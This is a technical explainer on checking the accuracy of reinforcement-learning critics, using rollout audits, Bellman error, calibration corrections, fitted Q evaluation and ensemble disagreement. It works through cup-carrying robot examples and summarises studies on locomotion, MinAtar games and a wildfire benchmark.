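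Van der Laan and Kallus also adjusted the output of fixed critics for hopper, the one-legged walking task, using 11 target policies and 20 random splits of the data. Their preferred adjustment reduced the Bellman calibration error by over 20%, but the mean squared Bellman error barely changed, and the error in the policies' estimated returns fell by only about 2%.

### Stability under further updates

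These properties all describe a critic at one moment. Whether it stays accurate also depends on how updating one estimate changes the others.

In the cup example from the first section, the first movement had an estimate of 5 and a target of 6.2, a gap of 1.2. Suppose an update raises the first estimate to 6 and, because the network represents the two movements similarly, also raises the second from 8 to 9.5. The target is now −1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 7.55, so the gap has grown to 1.55. More updates like this would keep widening the gap. If the second estimate had risen by only 0.5, the gap would have shrunk to 0.65.

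Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, state the condition for a whole dataset. Let u_t be the list of gaps between estimates and targets after t updates, and let η be the learning rate. Then

u_{t+1} = (I + ηA) u_t

where I is the identity matrix, and the matrix A captures how strongly an update for one recorded action changes the other estimates and their targets. Each eigenvalue λ of A corresponds to a pattern of errors that every update multiplies by 1 + ηλ. The errors diverge if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

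The result assumes that updates are very small and that the highest-valued actions and the network's pattern of generalisation have stabilised. It also leaves out target networks and policy constraints. In one run within that setting, Yue and colleagues used updates 450 to 500 to predict a collapse at update 605, and the network failed at that point.

Two critics with identical estimates can have different matrices, so measuring value error at the end of pretraining doesn't establish stability. Fine-tuning also changes A, because it changes the data and the policy's actions. Stability doesn't imply accuracy either, since the gaps can shrink while the estimates remain far from the true returns.

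### Whose value is the critic estimating?

Suppose the robot can carry the cup along a short route past an obstacle or a longer, clear one. The pretrained policy often hits the obstacle, so its expected returns are 4 for the short route and 7 for the long one. A more skilled policy would earn 9 on the short route and 7 on the long one. A critic that predicts 4 and 7 is accurate for the pretrained policy, but it ranks the routes in the wrong order for the better policy that fine-tuning is supposed to find.

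Such a critic is still useful. If an agent always takes the action with the highest true Q-value for its current policy, the resulting policy is at least as good as the current one. But the Q-values change when the policy does, so the critic has to keep learning. Dong and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains why pretraining a critic often helped so little in their experiments. They also tried three ways to move the critic towards a better policy's values using only stored data, but none improved its preference accuracy.

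An auditor therefore has to specify the policy before measuring any error. This matters for IQL, whose critic doesn't learn the values of the policy that IQL produces. If an agent uses its critic to choose among the policy's proposals, the relevant returns are those of the policy and critic together.

If a team discards the pretrained critic, none of these properties matter for what happens next. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) doesn't pretrain one at all. It trains the policy by imitation, then creates a new critic when fine-tuning begins and briefly trains it on the stored data. The other uses have different requirements:

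| Use of the pretrained critic | Properties it needs | Whose returns matter |
|---|---|---|
| None (discarded) | None | None |
| Choosing among candidate actions | Ranking of actions within each state, especially at the top | The agent that will act afterwards |
| Guiding fine-tuning | Scale that matches new rewards, correct differences between actions, stability | The pretrained policy at first, then each improved policy |
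| Extending a planner's look-ahead | Small value error, in the same units as rewards | The agent that will act after the look-ahead |
| Stopping the agent below a fixed predicted value | Calibration against actual returns, and enough information to separate risky states from safe ones | The deployed agent |
| Selecting the least promising runs for review | Ranking of states | The deployed agent |

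## How can value estimates be checked by running the agent?

The most direct way to check a value function is to run the agent repeatedly from the same state, average the returns from these runs, or rollouts, and compare that average with the critic's prediction. This test, called a rollout audit, measures value error itself, however the critic was trained. But it usually requires a simulator and many runs, and setup mistakes can make an accurate critic look wrong.

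### The basic audit

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Choose the states to test, for example a random sample of the states the policy passes through.
3. Record the critic's prediction for each state.
4. Run the policy from each state to the end of the episode, several times.
5. Calculate each run's discounted return, using the discount factor from training, and average the returns for each state.
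6. Compare the predictions with these averages, both in groups and by rank.

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 6 for the robot arm's starting position. In three of four runs, the arm puts the cup on the shelf and earns 6.2, as in the first section. In the other run, it drops the cup at the last step and earns −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The average is about 4.2, so the prediction looks about 1.8 too high. If the arm had dropped the cup in two of the four runs, the average would have been about 2.2, so four runs are too few to tell how large the error is.

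The returns also have to come from the policy that the critic is evaluating. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier tests compared critics with the returns of a separate reference policy, so a mismatch could come from a difference between the policies rather than an error in the critic. Its own test froze one policy and trained every critic to predict that policy's returns.

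The choice of states matters too. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) started from random states in the agent's stored experience and ran the current policy for up to 1,000 steps. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) ran three rollouts from each of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs on the halfcheetah running task and plotted how far the critic overestimated their values. As a control, it trained new critics from scratch on independently sampled data, which didn't show the same overestimation. This suggests the overestimation arose because the policy had been optimising against its own critic's errors.

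Grouping states by predicted value and comparing predictions with actual returns in each group can reveal errors that cancel in the overall average. If states with a predicted value of 2 have an average return of 4, and equally common states with a predicted value of 10 have an average return of 8, the critic has no overall bias, but its values are too spread out.

A critic's ranking score can depend heavily on which runs are compared. *CaPtain* (2026) tested a critic that predicts whether a simulated robot will complete its task. It measured the AUC, the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC was 0.970 over all runs but 0.904 among runs that shared a starting state. Part of the higher score therefore came from distinguishing easy starting states from hard ones, which doesn't help an agent choose what to do next.

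### Testing actions the policy would not take

To test an action that the policy would not choose, the auditor restores a saved simulator state, forces that action, and lets the frozen policy make all later decisions. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) defines the resulting estimate as

Q̂_K(s, a) = (1/K) × Σ_k Σ_t γ^t r_t^(k), with t running from 0 to T − 1

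where K is the number of rollouts, T is the maximum length of each, and r_t^(k) is the reward at step t of rollout k. Repeating this for several actions in the same state shows how the critic should have ranked them. If the agent has a memory, the auditor has to restore that as well. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), which tests actions in games this way, restores both the game state and the context in which the agent was deciding.

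*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) used copies of the environment to try out four candidate actions at each step. The critic valued the state that each action led to, and the agent took the action whose resulting state had the highest value. This raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% when the agent took the most common of the four candidates. Yet when candidates were compared using three test runs each, the critic had ordered only 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs where its two values were closest and 71% for the quarter where they were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one candidate succeeded in all three runs and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly. Its errors were mostly in close comparisons, where choosing the worse action makes little difference and three runs may not be enough to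 identify the better one.

*MA-WAM* (2026) tests a learned model that scores plans for several agents. To measure the effect of ranking mistakes, the paper also calculates how much return the agent loses by following the model's first choice. It divides this loss by the difference in return between the best and worst candidate plans from the same state.

A forced-action test can also fail to detect a poor ranking. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, compared how critics ranked the same sets of 64 candidate actions in a simulated maze. Measured against a reference ranking, a critic trained with temporal-difference learning had a Kendall's τ of 0.90, and a critic trained to recognise which goals an action leads to had a τ of 0.41. The reference ranking came from a separate group of value functions trained similarly to the better critic, so the gap may be somewhat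 exaggerated. Singh then executed each critic's first choice from a restored state and let the same policy finish the episode. The average returns differed by only 0.005, too little to distinguish from zero with 102 test cases and five rollouts per action. A competent policy can often recover from one poor action, so a single forced choice may change the return very little, whereas an agent that uses its critic at every step makes many such choices.

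### How an accurate critic can fail the test

Cutting episodes short leaves out later rewards. If rewards are never negative and never exceed r_max, stopping after T steps omits at most

γ^T × r_max / (1 − γ)

Stopping a run early leaves out later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the missing discounted reward is at most about 4.9 after 300 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a true value of 100, but a critic that predicted 100 would appear to overestimate by 4.9 if each run stopped at 300 steps. Adding the critic's own prediction at the cut-off would account for the missing reward, but the test would then partly compare the critic with itself.

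Discounting causes a larger discrepancy if the auditor uses ordinary evaluation scores, which usually add up rewards without discounting them. Over 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 each, the score is 1,000, but the discounted return at γ = 0.99 is about 100. A guaranteed success 100 steps from now, with a reward of 1, has a value of 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, which an operator could badly misread as a 37% chance of success. Some algorithms also rescale rewards during training, so the auditor has to convert their predictions back to the original units.

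Hidden state is harder to deal with. Suppose the cup is opaque and the robot can't tell whether it's full. The policy earns 2 on average with a full cup and 10 with an empty one, and both are equally common, so the right prediction is 6. If the auditor saves a simulator state in which the cup is full, every rollout from it will start with a full cup. The average return will be 2, so the correct prediction of 6 will look 4 too high.

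*Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) explains that the auditor should instead sample the hidden variables from their probability distribution given everything the agent has observed. In the example, half the rollouts would start with a full cup. Exact sampling is often infeasible in a complex simulator. A starting point taken from a real system has no recorded hidden values to load.

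### How many rollouts does it take?

If returns from a state have a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent rollouts needed to estimate their average to within h, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = (1.96 × σ / h)²

If returns have a standard deviation of σ = 20 and the margin of error is h = 2, testing one state-action pair takes n = (1.96 × 20 / 2)² ≈ 384 rollouts. Testing 1,000 pairs takes about 384,000. Halving the margin of error to 1 would quadruple both numbers.

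An audit that only measures the critic's average bias can use far fewer rollouts per pair. With the same σ, three rollouts for each of 1,000 pairs give an average bias with a sampling error of about 20/√3,000 ≈ 0.37, plus the uncertainty from which pairs were sampled. But the estimate for each pair has a standard error of 20/√3 ≈ 11.5, so even a perfect critic would appear to have an RMSE of about 11.5. The auditor can correct for this by estimating the standard error from the spread of repeated rollouts and subtracting its square from the squared RMSE. The noise also makes the critic's rankings look less accurate than they are.

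Comparing two actions with independent rollouts takes twice as many rollouts per action as estimating one action's value, about 768, because both averages are noisy. Common random numbers reduce this number. The simulator applies the same random events to both actions, so luck affects the two returns similarly and partly cancels in their difference. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, about 77 rollouts per action are enough.

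For some agents, even a modest audit takes a lot of compute. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) considered using rollouts to value the actions of agents that manage computer networks. Valuing every action in 30 runs would have taken 114,520 resumed episodes and about 6,000 GPU-hours. In a smaller test of 102 actions, the rollouts showed no effect for 75, including all 19 that a separate method had identified as harmful. Before 85 of the 102 actions, the agent's estimated chance of success was already 0, so no action could lower it. An action's effect on return can therefore be a poor measure of harm when the policy nearly always fails.

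### Agents in the physical world

An operator can't restore a real robot to the exact state it was in halfway through a movement, but can put the objects back in nearly the same place and start again. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mulligan* to train and test robots on real manipulation tasks. In each round, they kept the policy fixed and ran 50 evaluation episodes without intervention, from object positions that weren't in the training data.

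Each run provides a return for every state it visits, so 50 runs can yield thousands of predictions to check. But all the states in one run share the same ending, so the evidence is much closer to 50 independent tests than to thousands. If the true success rate is 86%, the success rate measured over 50 runs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Choosing the starting states carefully makes these runs more informative. In one of Ankile and colleagues' examples, a policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting states. If all starting states are equally common, the success rate was about 47% in that quarter and 99% elsewhere. A critic that predicted 86% everywhere would be right on average but 39 points too high in the difficult quarter. An auditor could run more tests there and weight the results to recover the overall average.

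The operator can also make the agent take different first actions from the same starting state, provided those actions are safe. Recorded data may be the only evidence for actions that are dangerous or states that are hard to recreate.

### Auditing predictions of risk

Some critics predict a whole distribution of returns for each action instead of the average. Their predictions could help an operator choose a safer action, but only if the predicted differences in risk are real. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether they are, using 33 agents that had learned to play Breakout, Seaquest or Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each agent used one of three algorithms, QR-DQN, C51 or IQN, which represent the distribution in different ways.

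The audit compares the two actions with the highest predicted average returns. Suppose action A always earns 5, while action B earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their averages are the same, but a cautious operator would prefer A. Prasad measures this kind of trade-off by matching the two distributions from their worst outcomes to their best:

excess gap = average gap between matched outcomes − gap between the two averages

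For A and B, the excess gap is (5 + 5)/2 − 0 = 5. If B earned 6 or 8 instead, the gap would be (1 + 3)/2 − 2 = 0, because B would always be better.

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by the excess gap that the critic predicted, and tested 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions. Every rollout restarted the game from a saved copy, forced the action, and followed the agent's policy until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

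Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the upper end of the 95% interval for the measured one. A prediction counted as confirmed only if the measured trade-off was larger than the chance differences between two halves of the same action's rollouts. The table shows the share of predictions in the top 2% that the audit refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
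|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit tested 1,617 states from across the whole ranking and confirmed none. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 rollouts gave exactly the same return, yet the critic predicted an excess gap as large as 0.44. Hidden state didn't explain the refutations. Prasad saved copies from up to 16 visits to each state, and where different copies had similar average returns, the refutation rate was about as high as elsewhere or higher.

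A small predicted gap is almost impossible to refute, so the high refutation rates in the top 2% don't by themselves show that the strongest predictions were the least accurate. Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predicted gaps among its tested states and repeated the analysis. The shuffled predictions had a refutation rate of 81%, compared with 79% for the real ones, so the critics were no better than chance at identifying where the risk was.

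These errors were also unrelated to the agents' scores. Across the 33 runs, the rank correlation between score and refutation rate was −0.07. Prasad audited Breakout agents at several points in training and found that their average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 while the refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88%.

To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average reward. The agent can see the size of the gamble. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 predicted trade-offs (97%), and the other four were all in states where the gamble's size was zero. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs. So the audit could detect real risk, and QR-DQN could learn accurate distributions in at least one simple task.

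Two earlier versions of the audit produced convincing but wrong results. In one, Prasad copied the whole game, including its random number generator. Every rollout from a copy then played out identically, so the game appeared to contain no risk and all of the predicted risk looked false. The code gave no error, and Prasad noticed only because the game's random events were the same each time. Giving each restarted copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

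The other mistake was that Prasad counted any measured excess gap above a small fixed threshold as real, which "confirmed" two-thirds of the predictions when all of them were noise. The gap can't be negative, so even two samples from the same distribution will usually have a gap above zero. With 200 rollouts, this noise floor averaged about 0.07 in one Breakout state and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of repetitions. The floor shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts, so 2,000 rollouts reduce it by a factor of about 3. The final audit also compared each result with the noise expected in that state.

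Prasad then tried to recalibrate the critics by fitting the best non-decreasing curve from predicted to measured gaps on some states and applying it to others. In the corridor, this kept 98–99% of the real trade-offs with no refutations. In the MinAtar games, the only curve that lowered the refutation rate shrank the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size and left no real trade-offs identified. The predictions lacked information about the true risk, and rescaling couldn't add it, as with the constant critic in the previous section.

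The paper is a single-author preprint, but Prasad released the code, trained agents and raw returns, and the main experiments cost less than $9 in computing time. The agents learned by playing, not from stored data. The audit also tested the shape of the predicted return distributions, so the predicted averages could still have been accurate. The critics sometimes helped identify the less risky action. In the top 2% of Breakout states where the rollouts showed a clear difference in risk, QR-DQN chose the action with the better worst-case returns 81% of the time, against 44% for simply choosing the higher predicted average. In Seaquest it did so only 34% of the time, against 63%. Prasad found no way to tell from the critic alone which result to expect.

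### Auditing the credit given to each action

A critic can predict returns well and still be wrong about how much each action contributes to them. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested this in a simulated wildfire. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) try to contain a fire on a 64 × 64 grid, each choosing among 20 actions at every step. They all receive the same reward, which is lower the more the fire burns. The critic predicts the team's return for each action an agent could take. As in the first section, an action's credit is its advantage over the policy's average action, here with the other agents' current actions held fixed.

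To measure the true credit, Moghaddasi saved a moment of the fire, tried each of an agent's 20 actions from that moment, and ran the episode to its end. He repeated this 16 times, using the same random events for all 20 actions within each repeat but different events between repeats. This sharing avoids Prasad's first mistake because the repeats still sample many possible futures. In a separate test of one-step credit, using independent random events instead of shared ones made the variance 934 times larger.

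For each of four critics, the audit covered eight agents at eight saved moments. The critics' predictions explained 91–95% of the variance in returns, but the credit they gave to actions was far too large. Its RMSE was 9 to 16 times that of giving every action zero credit. Replays from earlier in the fire, with 64 per action, gave a ratio of 20 to 42. More replays raise the ratio because they reduce noise, which inflates the measured credit and therefore the error of assigning zero.

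These results are compatible because a single action had very little effect on the return. For one critic, the typical error in predicted return was about 0.0117, while the typical measured credit was about 0.00014, roughly 80 times smaller. So the critic could predict returns accurately by the usual standard and still make errors much larger than the effect of any one action. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in each of the 16 replays, but the critic still gave them different amounts of credit.

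A critic whose credit estimates are less accurate than assigning zero credit may still be useful for training. If two actions have true credits of 1 and −1, a critic that assigns 10 and −10 is off by 9 each time, whereas zero is off by only 1. But the critic ranks the actions correctly, and the version of PPO used in this study rescales credit before using it. Moghaddasi couldn't determine whether the critics ranked actions correctly, because with 16 replays the measured credit was about as large as its noise. Even 256 replays per action, tried for one critic, didn't reach the precision that Moghaddasi had set in advance.

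Other evidence suggests that the rankings weren't very informative. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft (median rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99), although these agents have different abilities. Untrained critics of the same design showed the same agreement. Teams trained on the critics' credit did no better than teams that received only the shared reward, with burn scores of 27.0% and 26.6% (lower is better). Training on credit calculated by replaying one step in the simulator reduced the score to 20.9%.

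A limit on network outputs had stopped half of the policies trained on the critics' credit from changing, which could have explained the poor result. When Moghaddasi removed the limit and retrained them, most kept learning, but all eight still let more burn than the matching teams trained on the shared reward. This study, too, has a single author. Its agents also learned through interaction, so the errors may be larger or smaller for critics pretrained on stored data.

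## What can be checked from logged data alone?

A team that has no simulator and can't safely run the agent has to check its critic against recorded transitions. Each transition contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but not the return that the current policy would have earned from there. Offline checks replace that missing return with a prediction, either from the critic being tested or from a second one. The team should keep some episodes out of training for these checks, because a network can fit its training targets closely and still be wrong on other data.

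### Bellman error

The Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and its expected target:

ε(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − E[r + γQ̂(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the policy at s′

A small Bellman error does not imply that a value estimate is accurate, even though the true value function is the only function with a Bellman error of zero for every state and action. Fujimoto and colleagues give two reasons why.

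One is cancellation. If e is the value error, then

ε(s, a) = e(s, a) − γE[e(s′, a′)]

so errors in the same direction on both sides of the equation mostly cancel. A uniform shift therefore almost disappears, as it did from the calibration error in the earlier example. If every value is 50 too low and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error on each non-terminal transition is −50 − 0.99 × (−50) = −0.5. A critic whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1. Choosing the critic with the smaller Bellman error would mean choosing the one that is 50 times less accurate.

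The last transition of an episode is more revealing because no next value follows it, so the error there is the full −50. In episodes of 200 steps, the average absolute error is still only (199 × 0.5 + 50)/200 ≈ 0.75, so the auditor has to check terminal transitions separately. This check isn't possible in tasks that never end.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the same Bellman error is compatible with a wide range of value errors. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states and actions that the policy visits, and γ = 0.99, the average absolute value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

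Keeping the sign of the Bellman errors makes it possible to calculate the value error. At any state and action, it equals the average signed Bellman error over the policy's discounted future from that point, divided by 1 − γ. For the shifted critic in a task that never ends, this gives −0.5/0.01 = −50, the correct value error. But the calculation needs transitions in the same proportions as the policy would encounter them, which data from a different policy don't provide.

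The other reason is missing data. In the cup example from the first section, the correct values are 6.2 for the first movement and 8 for the second. Suppose the dataset contains the first movement but not the second one that the policy would make. A critic that assigns 18 to the second and 15.2 to the first has no Bellman error on the recorded transition, since −1 + 0.9 × 18 = 15.2, but its values are too high by 10 for the second movement and 9 for the first. Any other value for the second movement would also give zero error if the first were set to match, so infinitely many wrong critics fit the data.

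Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on five simulated locomotion tasks. They took a fully trained TD3 policy and collected data from increasingly noisy versions of it. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) trains a critic by reducing the Bellman error directly, adjusting the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) adjusts only the left side, towards a target from a frozen copy of the network. The table gives their results for Humanoid, a two-legged walking task, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

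| Noise in the data | BRM: squared Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

From the first row to the last, BRM's Bellman error fell to about a sixteenth of its initial value, while its value error rose tenfold. At the highest noise level, FQE's Bellman error was thousands of times larger than BRM's, but its value error was about one-sixth as large. FQE had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks.

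Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when they compared only critics trained by the same algorithm, on data from the policy itself. A team could still reasonably use Bellman error to compare two versions of one critic under those conditions, but not to compare CQL with IQL.

These experiments had no randomness in the environment or the policy. When there is randomness, an auditor can't compute the Bellman error from a single transition, only the temporal-difference (TD) error, which replaces the expected target with the observed one. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why squaring it causes trouble:

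average squared TD error = average squared Bellman error + average variance of the target

The variance depends on the critic, so a critic can score lower because its predictions for different outcomes are too similar. Suppose the first step of a task earns nothing and leads with equal probability to state A, where the episode ends with a reward of 0, or to state B, where it ends with a reward of 10. Without discounting, the correct values are 5 at the start, 0 in A and 10 in B. The correct critic has a squared TD error of 25 on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of 12.5. A critic that predicts 5, 2.5 and 7.5 has a squared error of 6.25 on both steps, so its average is half that of the correct critic.

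### Estimating and correcting Bellman calibration

Bellman calibration requires predictions to match their average targets only within groups of states that share a predicted value. Averaging over a group removes most of the randomness in the targets, so calibration is easier to estimate than the Bellman error of each state. Estimation is still difficult because the recorded actions came from the behaviour policy, b, while the targets should reflect the policy under test, π.

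Van der Laan and Kallus handle this with a doubly robust target. They train a model q̂(s, a) to predict the target for each action, then correct it using the recorded outcome:

Ŷ = Σ π(a′|s) q̂(s, a′) + [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × (r + γv̂(s′) − q̂(s, a))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and a is the recorded action.

Suppose a robot can grip a cup slowly or quickly. The policy chooses each grip half the time, but the operators gripped slowly in 75% of the recordings. The model correctly predicts a target of 6 for the slow grip, but it predicts 4 for the quick grip, where the correct target is 5. Its average prediction under the policy is therefore 5. Recordings of the slow grip need no correction, so Ŷ is 5. For the quick grip, the policy's probability divided by the operators' is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so Ŷ is 5 + 2 × (5 − 4) = 7. The average of Ŷ over the recordings is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 ×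 7 = 5.5, the correct answer for the policy.

The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right average if either the model or the probability ratio is correct. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. The method breaks down when the operators rarely or never gripped quickly. If they almost never did, the ratio would be huge for the few recordings of quick grips, and those recordings would dominate the estimate. With no quick grips at all, there would be no data for correcting the model.

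To run the test, the auditor groups held-out states by predicted value and compares each group's average prediction with its average Ŷ. Squaring the gaps between these averages would overstate the calibration error, because noise creates gaps even when the critic is perfect. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore multiply each transition's gap by a gap estimated from the other transitions, so that independent noise cancels on average.

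The same calculation can correct the critic without retraining it:

1. Group the states by the critic's original predictions.
2. Replace the prediction for each group with its average target.
3. Recalculate the targets, which contain the predictions that have just changed.
4. Repeat until the predictions settle.

If a critic's values are 50 too low everywhere and γ = 0.99, each round removes only 1% of the remaining error. Reducing the error to 0.5 therefore takes about 460 rounds, though each round takes little compute because it is mostly averaging. Errors in the targets are a bigger concern, because targets that are 0.1 too high on average make the corrected values 0.1/0.01 = 10 too high.

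The correction works best when a critic's estimates are informative but on the wrong scale, as in van der Laan and Kallus's two simulations described earlier. After the rewards changed, a correction fitted to 100 new transitions reduced the critic's mean squared value error to about 63% of its original value. For the critic that stopped training after four rounds, the correction reduced the error to about 78%.

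The gains were smaller in their hopper test, where the best version reduced the calibration error to about 78% of its original size but barely changed the other errors. They used 60% of the recorded episodes to train a critic by FQE, 20% to fit the correction and 20% to test it. The best version chose its groups by fitting a non-decreasing curve once, then kept those groups fixed. A simpler version with ordinary bins reduced the calibration error only to about 87% and raised the squared Bellman error by 6%. Fitting a straight line, or a new non-decreasing curve in every round, could make the results worse.

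This experiment tested Q-values for recorded state-action pairs, so it didn't need the probability ratios. Van der Laan and Kallus chose this design because the data had limited overlap with several of the policies, which would have made the ratios noisy. The improvement therefore applies to the kinds of states and actions in the recordings and may not extend to those the policies would have reached on their own.

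A calibration test can detect values that are too spread out or too compressed, but, as described earlier, it misses uniform shifts and errors that cancel within a group.

### Training a second critic

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. FQE does this by freezing the policy and training a new critic from scratch on ordinary temporal-difference targets. The training has no pessimism penalty, and the frozen policy can't shift towards actions the new critic overrates. FQE estimates the return of the policy the team wants to use, which IQL's critic isn't trained to do.

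The auditor can then compare the two critics. If the CQL critic predicts −40 for a state and the FQE critic predicts 10, at least one is badly wrong. If the CQL critic's values are consistently lower, that would suggest that CQL's penalty has pushed them down. Agreement between the critics is weaker evidence, because both learned from the same data and may extrapolate to unfamiliar actions in the same wrong way.

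Researchers have mostly tested FQE by checking whether its predicted returns rank whole policies correctly. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) used predicted values to choose among policies trained with different settings. According to He's (2020) summary for the news site Synced, the team chose FQE because it is simple and scalable, and their results depended on the offline algorithm, the method of estimating Q and the statistic used for ranking. Paine and colleagues concluded that, with careful control of such factors, they could reliably rank policies and pick one close to the best in the set.

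Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, got less encouraging results when they varied the data. They compared several methods' estimates of each policy's return with its true return, measured over at least 1,000 episodes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 on tasks from RL Unplugged, where the data cover a wide range of behaviour and the policies had learned from the same data. It was only 0.25 on tasks from D4RL, where the data are often narrower and the policies had learned separately.

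On D4RL, FQE had the smallest average error, and choosing the policy with the highest FQE estimate lost the least return. But importance sampling, which uses no critic, ranked the full set of policies better. It reweights recorded rewards by how much more or less likely the evaluated policy was than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions. No method came close to perfect estimates on either collection. On some tasks, FQE severely overestimated the returns of poor policies, which is dangerous in a check before deployment. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, no method had a good average error.

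FQE also has its own settings, such as network size and training length, and different settings can produce very different estimates. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" because the tool for choosing settings needs settings itself.

More recent work tries to choose among several second critics using held-out data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, introduced LSTD-Tournament, which compares candidate critics in pairs. Van der Laan and colleagues developed a related method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV). To test candidate Q₁ against Q₂, PBV multiplies their difference by Q₁'s TD error on each transition and averages the products:

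| average of (Q₁ − Q₂)(s, a) × (Q₁(s, a) − r − γQ₁(s′, a′)) |

Because the method averages before taking the absolute value, random outcomes cancel instead of favoring the wrong critic. If Q₂ is correct, the difference Q₁ − Q₂ is Q₁'s value error. If Q₁ is also 50 too low everywhere and γ = 0.99, the difference is −50 and the average TD error is −0.5, so the result is 25. If the correct critic is the candidate instead, its TD errors average zero and so does the result. PBV subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, which limits the influence of bad comparison critics. It then selects the candidate whose worst result is smallest.

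The table shows the average error in estimated returns when each method was used to choose the critic. Errors in the two hopper columns are in the original units of return. Errors for DeepOPE, the benchmark based on Fu and colleagues' policies and the D4RL data, are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies.

| Selection method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
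|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament (unnormalised) | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Smallest squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both pairwise methods clearly beat squared TD error, and PBV did better than LSTD-Tournament on hopper. PBV's error roughly tripled when the data contained too little of what the policies would do (poor coverage).

The DeepOPE tests covered 220 combinations of task, dataset and policy, with 60 FQE critics to choose from in each. The average error was about 0.6 of the range between the best and worst policies. Someone who knew only the ends of that range could always guess the midpoint and never be off by more than 0.5. Some of the error may come from the FQE critics themselves, since a selection method can't do better than its best candidate. Either way, on data like these, an FQE estimate isn't accurate enough for an auditor to confirm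 the scale of another critic's predictions.

Van der Laan and colleagues also weighted the transitions to match the states and actions the policy would visit. In tests where about a tenth of the recorded episodes came from the policy itself, mild weighting gave lower average errors than no weighting. On the original DeepOPE data, it made almost no difference (0.598 against 0.599).

### Disagreement between critics and drift during training

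Many offline methods train several critics that start from different random weights. Where the critics disagree about a value, at most one can be right, so a wide spread is a useful warning. A narrow spread is not much reassurance, because

average squared error of the critics = (error of their average)² + variance between them

and disagreement measures only the variance. Suppose five critics predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for an action whose true value is 2. The variance is 0.4, but the squared error of their average is 64.

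Critics can share an error because they learned from the same data, have the same architecture or use the same pessimism penalty. Some methods also train them towards the same targets. Chen and colleagues' ten critics, described earlier, share targets in every update, so part of their agreement comes from the algorithm's design. The spread of the critics' estimates is more informative if an auditor trains each critic separately, on a different random sample of episodes and with its own targets. The auditor can also compare the spread for the policy's actions with the spread for recorded actions. If it is much wider for the policy's actions, the critics are probably extrapolating. Even separately trained critics can extrapolate in the same direction, though.

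A simpler check uses known limits on the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every true value lies between 0 and 100. A prediction of 150 or −40 must be wrong, whichever policy the critic evaluates and however little data there is. The check misses errors that stay within this range, such as a prediction of 20 for a state whose true value is 70.

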